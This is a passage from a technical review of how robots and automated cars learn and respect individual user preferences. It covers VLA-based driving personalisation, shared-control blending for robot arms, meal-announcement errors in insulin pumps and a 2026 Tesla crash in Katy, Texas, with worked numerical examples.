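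In their approach, experts write the rules, and users only say which of two drives they prefer. Chen and colleagues also don't ask users to do any mathematics. The four methods in their study were dividing 100% among the objectives, rating each one's importance on a scale, comparing the objectives' names in pairs, and comparing routes that were each best for one objective. A standard calculation turns the pairwise answers into weights.

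This answers the complaint about notation, but the importance weights people give have no meaning apart from the units of the objectives. In the rescue example, equal weights make travelling one block of road as bad as crossing one fire zone. If the robot measured distance in metres and a block were 100 metres long, the same weights would make one metre as bad as one fire zone, and the robot would take the shortest route through the fire. Asking people to compare whole routes avoids this problem because they can see the consequences.

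The disagreement between the four methods also doesn't necessarily measure how uncertain the preference is. If all four got a person's preference wrong in the same way, the interval would be narrow but wrong, and the proof would hold for a preference the person doesn't have. Chen and colleagues did not test which method came closest to the plans that people liked.

The division of labour also lets experts decide what a preference can be about. A rider who gets carsick on winding roads cannot express this through a formula about speed and stopping distance. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their method depends on expert input, and suggest that large language models could translate plain-language descriptions into formulas. A user would still need to check the translation, since proving that a system follows a mistranslated rule does not guarantee what the user wanted.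 One way would be to show the user a few trajectories that satisfy the formula and a few that violate it.

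## The view that a general policy should be adapted to each user from data

A rider who gets carsick on winding roads can say so, even if no engineer has written a formula for it. Some researchers therefore start with a large model that understands ordinary language and can already drive or handle objects. This is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and text as input and produces movements. The researchers then adapt the model to each person, using records of how the person drives and what they say during the ride.

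Simpler policies can also adapt to users, but only in ways a designer has chosen in advance. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one driving policy that takes weights on efficiency, comfort, speed and aggressiveness as input, so its style can change during a trip without retraining. *StyleDrive* (2025) gives driving models a style label, such as aggressive or conservative, and tests them on replayed real traffic. The replayed cars do not react, so the test cannot show how other drivers would respond to an aggressive merge.

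In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such labels are too coarse for behaviour that varies continuously, and that language alone cannot convey the fine details of control. They recorded 50 people driving the same four simulated routes two to eight times each, and they treat each driver as having a separate style. The repeats show how much one person's driving varies from trip to trip, which researchers need to know before attributing a difference between two people to style.

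A model that understands language does not automatically follow preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf VLAs on simulated robot-arm tasks that came with a preference, such as picking up a mug by its handle. When the preference was about how to perform a skill, the best model completed every task, but its average score for satisfying the preference was 25%. When the preference affected which object to choose, it completed 19% of the tasks. The general model therefore needs further training. For cars, the main example of how to do this is the system in *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

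### Learning a driver's habits

Wang and colleagues collected data from 30 drivers. Each filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The scenarios included merging, overtaking, unprotected turns and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars.

The system learns to connect the questionnaire with the driving. One network turns a driver's answers into a list of numbers called a user embedding. A second network does the same for a short stretch of driving, based on the camera images, the car's motion and the driver's actions. Training brings the two lists closer together if they come from the same driver and pushes them apart otherwise. For driver m, it minimizes

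L = −log( exp(sim(pₘ, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(pⱼ, b)/τ) )

where b is the embedding of a stretch of m's driving, pⱼ is the embedding of driver j's answers, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The fraction has the same form as the noisily rational model, with 1/τ in place of β. It is the probability of matching the driving to the right questionnaire. For example, if there are three drivers, the similarities are 0.9 for the right one and 0.5 and 0.1 for the others, and τ is 0.2, this probability is 87%.

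After training, the system needs only the questionnaire to produce an embedding, so it can be used for someone whose driving it has never observed.

### A correction to a general plan

The underlying VLA, SimLingo, predicts a path and a speed profile, from which the system derives a base action. Drive My Way adds a small personal correction:

a = a_base + a_Δ

The correction is one of a fixed set of speed and steering changes, so the general model does most of the planning and the correction expresses the driver's style. Wang and colleagues say this keeps planning safe, but their training also adjusts the part of the model that predicts the path and, more lightly, the language model. The base plan can therefore change too, and there is no proof that the sum of the two actions is safe. Dong and colleagues retrain only the final part of their model, which outputs the trajectory.

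To learn the corrections, Drive My Way uses a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model samples four candidate actions for the same situation, and each receives a reward R. The algorithm then compares each candidate with the group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. For long-term habits, the reward is how similar the sampled action is to what the driver did.

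Each driver's data also helps train the model for someone else. The system finds the driver with the least similar embedding and rescales the recorded action to estimate how that person would have acted in the same situation. The printed formula seems to invert the ratio. If a bold driver accelerates twice as hard on average as a cautious one, the estimate for the cautious driver should be half the bold driver's acceleration, but the formula doubles it.

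### From "I'm late" to a reward

Habits do not tell the car that its rider is in a hurry today. For short-term wishes, Wang and colleagues wrote nine instructions for each of the 20 scenarios, covering three styles at three levels of directness. A large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scenario, then proposes the numbers for a reward function:

R = w_s·(safety) + w_e·(efficiency) + w_c·(comfort)

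The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The efficiency term is exp(−α·|v − v_pref|), which is highest when the speed v equals the preferred speed v_pref. The language model sets the three weights, the preferred speed and all the thresholds, within upper bounds for each style. Experts then review its proposals.

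Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 16 metres behind a vehicle moving at 4 metres per second. For "I'm late", the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the preferred speed is 10 m/s, and the minimum time to collision is 2.5 seconds. For "drive gently", the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the preferred speed is 6 m/s, and the minimum is 4 seconds. If α is 0.2 and all four candidate speeds are comfortable, the rewards and advantages are:

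| Speed | Time to collision | Reward, "I'm late" | Advantage | Reward, "drive gently" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 8.0 s | 0.72 | −0.29 | 1.00 | +1.11 |
| 8 m/s | 4.0 s | 0.84 | +0.36 | 0.93 | +0.89 |
| 10 m/s | 2.7 s | 1.00 | +1.34 | 0.39 | −0.95 |
| 12 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.54 | −1.41 | 0.36 | −1.05 |

Training with these rewards makes 10 m/s more likely after "I'm late" and less likely after "drive gently".

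Safety is only one term in the sum, so the other terms can outweigh it. If the vehicle ahead were close enough for 10 m/s to break the limit, that speed would still score 0.70 under "I'm late", more than the 0.68 for a safe 5 m/s. The weighted formulas in the previous section rule this out.

Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, object that rewards from a language model reflect its assumptions about a style, not measurements of people. The expert review does not fully answer this, since experts also have assumptions. For their own system, they recorded 15 people who were told to drive each of their simulated routes once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. At every step, the system finds the two most similar situations in the recordings for the chosen style and gives them to the VLA as examples. It learns to reject scenes that look similar but where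 the driver acted differently. To change style, it searches a different set of recordings.

This system's driving score was 6.7% to 11.6% higher than Drive My Way's, depending on the style, and its average speed was 19.8% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one. However, the people recorded were acting out a style on request, and someone who is actually late may drive differently. The system also offers everyone the same three styles.

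### How well Drive My Way matches its drivers

Wang and colleagues used Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in CARLA, to measure the effect of instructions. Drive My Way's efficiency score was 18.77% higher under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones, but its overall driving score was 3.89% lower. The difference in efficiency was 3.70% for SimLingo and 6.00% for a model with StyleDrive-like labels. It was only 2.6% for a version of Drive My Way with fixed reward weights but thresholds that still depended on the style, so most of the effect comes from changing the weights. The average speed was 6.18 m/s for conservative instructions, 6.34 for neutral and 7.72 for aggressive, so a rider would hardly notice the difference between the first two.

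Instructions also change how the car drives without overriding the driver's habits. In the emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed from 8.06 to 9.58 m/s with one driver's profile and from 4.61 to 4.97 m/s with another's. Even with that instruction, the second driver's car was much slower than the first driver's car without it.

To measure alignment with long-term habits, Wang and colleagues grouped the drivers by their recorded driving. The system then drove test routes with each driver's profile, and the alignment score was the share of routes on which its driving fell into that driver's group. Ten outside evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the system's driving was to the driver's own recordings. The baseline was a policy like that of Surmann and colleagues, with weights derived from each driver's data.

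| Driver | In training data? | Alignment, Drive My Way | Alignment, preference weights | Similarity, Drive My Way | Similarity, preference weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Each driver had 12 test routes, so 0.92 means 11 correct and 0.83 means 10. The apparent drop for new drivers is therefore a difference of one route. The main comparison covers only these four drivers, but the supplement gives scores for ten, which range from 0.67 to 1.00 and average 0.85.

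The score shows that the car drives like someone in the right group, which is easier than driving like a particular person. How impressive this is depends on the number of groups, since a random guess between two groups would be right about half the time. The comparison with preference weights does not isolate the effect of the embedding, because the two systems also use different underlying driving models. When a version of Drive My Way condensed the questionnaire more crudely, the four drivers' scores fell to 0.67, 0.58, 0.25 and 0.50, which is better evidence that the information in the embedding matters.

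All of this took place in simulation. The evaluators judged whether the car drove like the driver, but nobody asked the drivers whether they enjoyed the ride. Some people may not want a car that drives the way they do.

### Spoken instructions in real cars

An earlier study, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), installed a vision-language model in a real car, a Lexus, and tested it with seven participants on a track. The model reads the camera image and the spoken instruction, then sets six parameters of the conventional controllers that drive the car. These parameters determine how sharply the car accelerates and how closely it follows its path. Setting them takes 1.6 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres, so the model is fast enough to adjust driving style but too slow to avoid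 an obstacle.

The researchers counted how often people took over from the car:

| Type of instruction | Standard controller | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.44% | 5.56% |
| Moderately direct | 12.12% | 6.06% |
| Indirect | 36.11% | 8.33% |

These percentages match 36, 33 and 36 instructions, so the middle row compares four takeovers with two. The totals would be 24 takeovers with the standard controller and 7 with the model. The standard controller kept its default settings whatever people said, so it was easy to beat.

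A second, more informative test examined the effect of memory. The car can store each user's past instructions, the settings it chose and the user's feedback, and look up similar cases later. Among three participants, the takeover rate was 6.67% with this memory, 24.44% without it and 44.44% with the standard controller. Remembering the user's history seems to help at least as much as understanding the instruction, although three participants are very few.

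Two more recent papers tested instructions on recordings of real traffic. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), annotators watched what a car did and wrote what a taxi passenger might have said to cause it. The driving model was prompted to follow such requests by default, but to choose the safest alternative and give a reason if a request was unsafe. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that instructions measurably changed the planned path, and that the effect depended on their phrasing, clarity and connection to the scene. Since the annotators based every instruction on something a driver had done, the data probably contain few requests that a car should refuse.

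Carmakers already sell this kind of system. A stock-exchange filing by Li Auto, a Chinese manufacturer, lists a VLA for driving as standard equipment on two electric models launched in the second half of 2025. According to 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, the VLA responds to commands such as "drive slower" and can store the speed the user previously drove on a road.

### Teaching preferences to robot arms

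Work on robot arms shows the benefits and limits of adaptation more clearly, because researchers can score the task and the preference separately. When Li and colleagues trained the best of their six models on demonstrations that satisfied the preferences, its average preference score rose from 38% to 82%, but it fell to 28% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout. Much of the behaviour the model learned was apparently tied to a particular scene. Training on more layouts helped more than training on more demonstrations of the same layouts.

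Adaptation can also damage a large model's general skills. A model trained first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences completed only 52% of tasks that came without a preference. Training on both kinds of data together raised this to 91%. Joint training also helped with implied preferences, such as that the robot should hold a mug by its handle when told that the mug has just come out of the microwave. But the jointly trained model completed 67% of tasks with preferences about motion, such as speed, compared with 90% after training on preferences alone.

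In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) have annotators name criteria in their own words and choose the better of two attempts on each. Choosing the better attempt overall is hard when, for example, one robot moves toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and the other uses a spatula but drops the toast. The reward model applies the two-option formula from earlier sections to each criterion separately. Because the criteria are ordinary text, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related. The policy then learns which behaviour goes with which scores, and a user can steer it by requesting different scores.

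On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method outperformed the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task, the training data included fast movements to the left peg but only slow ones to the right, and the policy still learned to reach the right peg quickly. For the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels in 295 comparisons. Some were surely synonyms, but the variety supports the claim that a few features chosen in advance would miss things people care about. However, the final policy still works with a fixed list of criteria, and someone has to choose the scores to request. The experiments also did not include separate profiles for different users.

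Human labels are expensive, so *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to provide the labels instead. This raises the same concern as rewards written by a language model, because the labels no longer come from the people the robot will serve.

### A few policies for many users

A separate policy for every user is hard to approve as well as to train. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer can hardly repeat these steps for thousands of individual policies, but a single policy for everybody tends to neglect people with unusual preferences. The paper's method sorts users into a small number of groups, and the manufacturer chooses how many.

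Each user labels a few short recordings of the robot as good or bad. The method first learns a general description of the robot's movements from everyone's recordings, without using the labels, so wrong labels cannot distort it. It then trains one reward function per group and alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates how well each group's reward function explains a user's labels:

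P(group k | labels of user i) = ρₖLᵢₖ / Σⱼ ρⱼLᵢⱼ

Here ρₖ is the prior probability of group k, and Lᵢₖ is the probability of all of user i's labels under that group's reward function. Suppose two groups are equally likely and a user has given three labels. If the first group's function gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, L is their product, 0.504. If the second gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, L is 0.12. The probability that the user belongs to the first group is then 81%, so the method assigns them to it.

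In the second step, the method retrains each group's reward function on its members' labels. It also includes everyone else's labels with a low weight, which keeps a small group's function from overfitting to a few errors.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. With 50 or 100 labels per user, policies for three or five groups of users led to higher satisfaction than a single policy or individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error. Individual policies did poorly because each had too few labels to learn from, so they might catch up if users gave more feedback.

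The general description of movements seems to contribute more than the small weights for outsiders. On the one-legged robot, average satisfaction fell from 0.766 with both to 0.747 without the small weights and 0.643 without the general description.

All the users were simulated, and each one's preference was a weighted sum of three features, such as posture and energy use. Proponents of large models consider this kind of preference too simple. Real users may also not fall into groups as neat as the simulated ones.

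### Unclear instructions and new users

These methods differ most when they have little data about a user. A policy with preference weights can serve a new user only after someone sets the weights or derives them from the user's driving. Drive My Way needs a questionnaire, but two people who give the same answers get the same embedding, even if they drive differently. In the Lexus, a new user starts with an empty memory, so the 24.44% takeover rate without memory is a rough estimate of the rate on the first rides. The grouping method could use the formula above to assign a new user to a group after a few labels, but the experiments evaluated only users who had supplied the training labels.

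When an instruction is unclear, most of the systems make their best guess. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with example commands to interpret indirect wishes, then chooses one of three driving styles. Drive My Way also produces an action every time. Li and colleagues note that their benchmark does not test when a robot should ask for clarification. In that benchmark, when a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest.

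*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) presents one of the few systems that can refuse a user's command or hold it for clarification. A model estimates the probability that the command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The car refuses the command if this probability is at least 80% and holds it for clarification if it is between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the car carries out the command if it relates to driving. In a test with 138 commands, the system blocked all 23 unsafe ones and none of the 105 safe ones. It held three of the ten borderline commands and refused none of them.

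The system also translates each command into a standard form, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic", before it chooses an action. On ten simulated scenes, this raised the share of commands carried out as intended from 65% to 90%, mainly by helping with paraphrased commands and commands in Chinese. But the simulated car ignores a held command and never asks for clarification, so the study cannot show whether a question would have resolved the doubt. The thresholds also apply only to danger, so the car would act at once on a harmless command like "Drive nicely", even though the rider has not said how fast or smoothly to drive.

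The reward-learning methods described earlier represent this kind of doubt by keeping a probability for each preference the user might have. A user embedding is a single point, so it does not indicate whether the system has good evidence about the person or only a questionnaire. As a result, the car drives just as decisively for a new user as for one it has plenty of data on.

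## The view that the user should keep a share of control

Supporters of shared control want the user to act throughout, while the machine interprets each command and helps carry it out. A car that has little data about a new rider, for example, could leave more of the driving to that rider. If the machine misinterprets what the user wants, the user can correct it within a second, for instance with another push on a joystick.

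The user also knows things that the machine does not. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, note that a person operating a robot arm knows what to look for in a cupboard and to be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. But steering every motion is slow and tiring. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, add that input devices are often noisy and may not control every direction in which the robot can move. The machine therefore has to help, so it must infer, at least roughly, what the user is trying to do.

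### Guessing the goal, then blending

Suppose a user with a joystick wants a robot arm to pick up one of two cups. Both cups are 20 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 15 cm to the left and the other 15 cm to the right, so each is 25 cm away. The user pushes the joystick, and the hand moves 5 cm straight towards the cup on the right.

*Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) gives a formula for guessing the goal G from a movement that began at S and has reached U:

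P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp( C(S→G) − C(path) − C(U→G) )

C(path) is the cost of the movement so far, and the other two terms are the costs of the best routes to G from the start and from the current position. The exponent is therefore minus the extra cost of reaching G by the user's path instead of the best route from the start. A goal becomes unlikely if the user's path would be a wasteful way to reach it.

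Suppose each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 0.4. The hand has moved 5 cm straight towards the right cup, which is now 20 cm away. The left cup is 24.1 cm away, so reaching it would take 29.1 cm in total instead of 25, an extra penalty of 1.64. If both cups were equally likely at the start, the right cup now has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.64)), or about 84%.

The robot then combines the user's command u with the action p that it would take to reach the likeliest goal:

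action = (1 − α)·u + α·p

The number α sets how much the robot contributes. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does. Suppose the joystick drifts, so the user's command is 5 cm per second straight ahead. The robot's action would be 3 cm per second to the right and 4 ahead. With α = 0.5, the hand moves 1.5 cm per second to the right and 4.5 ahead, which corrects part of the drift.

The same formula can work against the user. Suppose the user wants the left cup after all and commands 3 to the left and 4 ahead, but the robot still predicts the right cup. At α = 0.5, the formula cancels the leftward motion. With any higher α, the hand moves to the right while the user pushes left.

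For this reason, Dragan and Srinivasa make α depend on the robot's confidence. In their experiment, confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a fixed cutoff. This measure is simple but crude. If D is 40 cm, the robot's confidence is 0.63 when the hand is exactly between the two cups, although the hand's position doesn't show which cup the user wants.

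### Helping without choosing a goal

Javdani and colleagues avoid picking a goal. Their robot keeps its whole belief b, the probability of each goal, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

a* = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

Here x is the robot's position, and Q_g is the estimated cost of taking action a after the command u and then heading for goal g. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the user's command. Away from the objects, the result is roughly the user's command plus a pull towards every goal in proportion to its probability. With a pull of 5 cm per second, the two cups give:

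| Position of the hand | Probability of right cup | Sideways help | Forward help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm short of the cups | 50% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20 cm short of the cups | 84% | 2.0 to the right | 4.0 |
| Exactly between the cups | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly between the cups | 84% | 3.4 to the right | 0 |

In the first row, the robot has no information about which cup the user wants, but it can still move forward because both cups are ahead. In the third row, any movement that makes one cup easier to reach makes the other harder to reach, so the robot waits for the user.

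Finding the exact best action is intractable because the robot would have to plan for everything it might learn later. Hindsight optimization, the approximation in the paper's title, assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step, so the robot never acts just to gain information and never asks the user questions. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable because the user is already supplying information continuously and would probably find questions frustrating.

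They also fix a flaw in how the robot learns from movement. If the robot moves the hand towards the right cup and then treats this movement as the user's, it becomes more confident in its own guess. Their version updates the robot's belief only from the user's commands.

Both designs assume that the user's goal is on the robot's list. If the list contains only picking up the left cup and picking up the right one, and the user wants to push a cup aside, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between the two listed goals. A safer design also checks how well the best goal on the list explains the input, and returns full control to the user if the fit is poor.

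### Faster, but not always better liked

Eight students tested blending in the first study by Dragan and Srinivasa. They moved their arms to control HERB, a robot that tracked their bodies, and had to make it grasp the farther of two objects. A timid mode limited the robot's share of control, while an aggressive mode let the robot take over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. In half the trials, the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was nearer, so it started toward the wrong one.

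A task took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and hard tasks added 22.9 seconds. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but this figure depends heavily on the choice to make the robot wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive mode was faster for every user, and everyone preferred it. When the robot was wrong, people clearly preferred the timid mode. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, they were split, and some accepted a slightly longer time to feel more in control. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

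Javdani and colleagues compared blending with the whole-belief method. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With the whole-belief method they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021), and they noticed that they were faster. But their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the whole-belief method, with 4 as neutral. When rating how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.90 and the whole-belief method 4.10. Neither difference was statistically significant, so users did not clearly prefer blending. One user disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

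In earlier studies, some users also preferred more control, but completion times were about the same with or without it. In this study, people leaned towards control even though it made them slower. An engineer who measures only time and effort would choose the system that some users like less.

The recorded movements suggest one reason. Users who liked the whole-belief method let the robot do most of the task and gave small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In one user's trial, the conflict would have remained even if the robot had known the right object, because the user apparently wanted to take a different route to it. A robot can therefore be certain of the goal and still be wrong about how the user wants to reach it.

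People also steer in different ways. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users took direct paths, while others moved in one dimension at a time. If a user of the two-cup arm moves it straight ahead and then sideways, the goal formula stays at 50% until the hand is level with the cups. The robot could learn each person's style by updating the weights in the cost function C. However, if the robot helps aggressively when its prediction is wrong, the user's movements include the effort to fight it, which distorts the evidence. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty. Their model assumes that users ignore the assistance when they choose a command, but the users who liked it best changed their commands to take advantage of it.

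### Assistance from generative models

More recent systems estimate the user's intent from better evidence and offer more capable help. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) updates its belief about the goal from the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion. It sets the level of autonomy by the entropy of that belief, so the robot's share of control falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. For the two cups, the entropy is 1 bit at even odds and about 0.6 bits when one cup has a probability of 84%. Being close to the cups would no longer be enough for high confidence when the hand is halfway between them. Participants reported a strong sense of control and low workload.

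The older designs need a list of goals and a planner for each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can propose movements for tasks nobody listed. The simplest way to share control with a VLA is to blend its output with the joystick command, but *Assistron* (2026) finds that this can fail when the model has several ways to continue. Suppose the VLA is equally likely to move the arm left or right at 5 cm per second, and the user pushes right at 2 cm per second. If the model picks left, an even blend moves the arm left at 1.5 cm per second, against the user's command.

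*Assistron* instead treats the command as evidence about which of the model's actions the user wants:

P(a | u) ∝ P(u | a) · P_VLA(a)

If commands vary around the intended speed with a standard deviation of 4, the gentle push raises the probability of going right from 50% to 78%. The robot then makes one complete, sensible movement instead of averaging two different movements. In a test that involved placing a grape in a drawer, this approach gave more consistent help than linear blending.

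The method also deals with a mismatch between a joystick's commands and a large model's output. An earlier technique adds noise to the user's command and has the model turn the result into a plausible action. That technique requires the command to cover everything the model generates, but the model in *Assistron* generates 32 numbers per step, only 8 of which move the arm. *Assistron* therefore starts with a full sample from the model and steers it towards the command.

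### Brain and muscle signals

People who cannot move a joystick may be able to control a robot through brain signals, which are far noisier than joystick input. Suppose a decoder identifies the intended cup correctly 70% of the time. Three readings that agree raise the probability to 93%, if their errors are independent. Waiting for three readings may be fast enough for choosing a cup, but steering an arm takes several commands a second.

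*NOIR 2.0* (2025) uses the user's brain signals for high-level choices, such as which object to grasp and how, and leaves the detailed movements to the robot. Decoding these signals took considerable time and effort in the first version, and is now faster and more accurate. The robot also learns to anticipate the user's goals, so the user has less to communicate. However, the more the robot anticipates, the more its behaviour reflects the user's past choices rather than the present one.

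Other systems have the user and the machine share control of the movement itself. *NI-ACT* (2026), on brain-controlled manipulation, cites earlier work that improved grasping with a prosthetic arm by blending brain signals with vision-guided autonomy.

Electrodes on the skin can pick up the activity of muscles that a person still controls, but sweat, fatigue and small electrode shifts change the readings. One response is to rely less on these signals. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), which concerns operators' feelings about automated intervention, describes a prosthetic wrist that uses vision to rotate as the hand approaches an object. The user still helps to switch between phases and carries out the final grasp. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, likewise treats the human as the leader of the team.

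### When the meal announcement is wrong

Automated insulin delivery is shared control on a slower timescale. Most systems adjust background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrates. The user's entry can be wrong even when the software reads it correctly, unlike in the app faults described earlier, where the user knew the right dose and the software misread it.

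Suppose a person needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and enters 60 grams for a meal that contains 40. The pump gives 6 units instead of 4. If each unit lowers blood glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra 2 units would leave it 80 mg/dL below the target, at a dangerous 30 instead of 110. The system can stop the background insulin, but if that runs at 0.8 units an hour, stopping it for two hours withholds only 1.6 units.

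Late announcements cause a different error. Suppose someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate at noon and enters the meal at 12:45. By then the system has detected the rise in glucose and added 2 units of insulin. If it now gives the full 6 units for the meal, the total is 8. Subtracting the 2 units fixes this, but if the rise came from an earlier snack and the person is only now starting lunch, the meal needs all 6.

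This user almost certainly wants steady glucose, but the facts behind the input are uncertain. In the second case, the pump could resolve the uncertainty in seconds by asking when the meal began. In the first, it could give part of the dose at once and the rest when glucose readings confirm the meal, because insulin cannot be taken back once delivered. However, splitting the dose would raise glucose after meals for people who count carbohydrates accurately.

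### The override in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings on July 15 in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which assists with steering, acceleration and braking but leaves the driver fully responsible. Data from the car indicated that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight through an intersection where the street ended and traffic had to turn right.

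The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and some coverage claims more than its preliminary report does. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* presents the agency as having found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) says a human was steering, but the report mentions only the accelerator.

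It is also unclear what the driver meant by pressing the pedal. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), the driver told police about changing the music on the touch screen and said they eventually "passed out". According to the arrest affidavit, nobody used the brake in the last minute, the driver denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. The Next Web reports that investigators found phone searches about the system being "too timid" and "not aggressive enough". The pedal reading is the same whether the driver wanted more speed, which would fit the searches, or pressed the pedal unintentionally, as the driver's own account suggests.

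A model that assumes the driver is noisily rational would treat full throttle as strong evidence that the driver wants to go fast. It does not account for a driver who isn't choosing at all, unless the designer adds that possibility.

### Obey, filter or ask

The crash is a problem for the view that leaving the user in control is the safest response to uncertainty, because the user's input overrode the software. But an override is still useful because the car's sensors can fail, and a driver may need to accelerate off a railway crossing when the software detects no danger.

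A simple calculation helps to separate the cases. Let p be the probability that an input is a mistake, H the harm of obeying a mistaken input, and L the loss from blocking a genuine one. Obeying has the lower expected cost when p·H < (1 − p)·L, or

p < L / (H + L)

An unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but ignoring a press on the brake may kill someone. If wrongly ignoring the brake is 99 times as harmful as wrongly obeying it, the car should obey unless it is more than 99% sure that the driver made a mistake. Now suppose the driver presses full throttle towards a house, and wrongly obeying is 999 times as harmful as wrongly ignoring the command. The car should then obey only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.1%. The car should therefore treat the two pedals differently, even though both give it direct commands from the driver.

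A system can also modify an input or ask the user about it, rather than obeying or blocking it. A filter can remove a joystick tremor, limit how far an override can exceed the speed limit, or spread out an insulin dose, and still leave the user some influence. Asking works when there is time for an answer, as with a late meal announcement. At 70 mph a car covers about 94 metres in three seconds, so a question about the accelerator would come too late.

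All of this depends on the machine's estimates of p and H. A car that wrongly detects a house could hold back a driver who is trying to escape danger, so a machine that can filter the user's inputs needs more reliable perception than one that can only assist.

### Can people stay involved?

Shared control also requires effort from the user. The timid mode that protected people from HERB's mistakes slowed hard tasks when the robot was right. Someone who uses an arm for every meal may not want to steer it every time, and a person using a brain-computer interface may tire after a few choices.

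Reducing the user's effort can also make the user less involved. An arm that stops when the joystick is still keeps its user involved, but the whole-belief robot can move towards the objects without any input, so its user can begin to watch instead of act. A driver who supervises an automated car has even less to do until the car needs help.

A driver's share of control is of little use if the warning to take over comes too late. Condon reports that in spring 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stepped up an inquiry into crashes where Tesla's system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

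*Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS* (Oishi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the machine should track the user's mental state as well as the road. The project models trust and self-confidence as hidden variables and aims to prevent loss of attention, over-reliance and deliberate misuse. The system would give guidance or take control as needed. It would have to infer both what users want and whether they are paying attention from the same behaviour. For example, a motionless joystick can mean that the user is satisfied or has stopped watching.

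## Whether preferences can be recovered from behaviour

A choice of route can be as ambiguous as a motionless joystick. In the earlier calculations, a rider who takes the steady 25-minute route over the fast one with a one-in-ten chance of a jam may badly dislike being late (a lateness weight of −30), or may have no special dislike of lateness but follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

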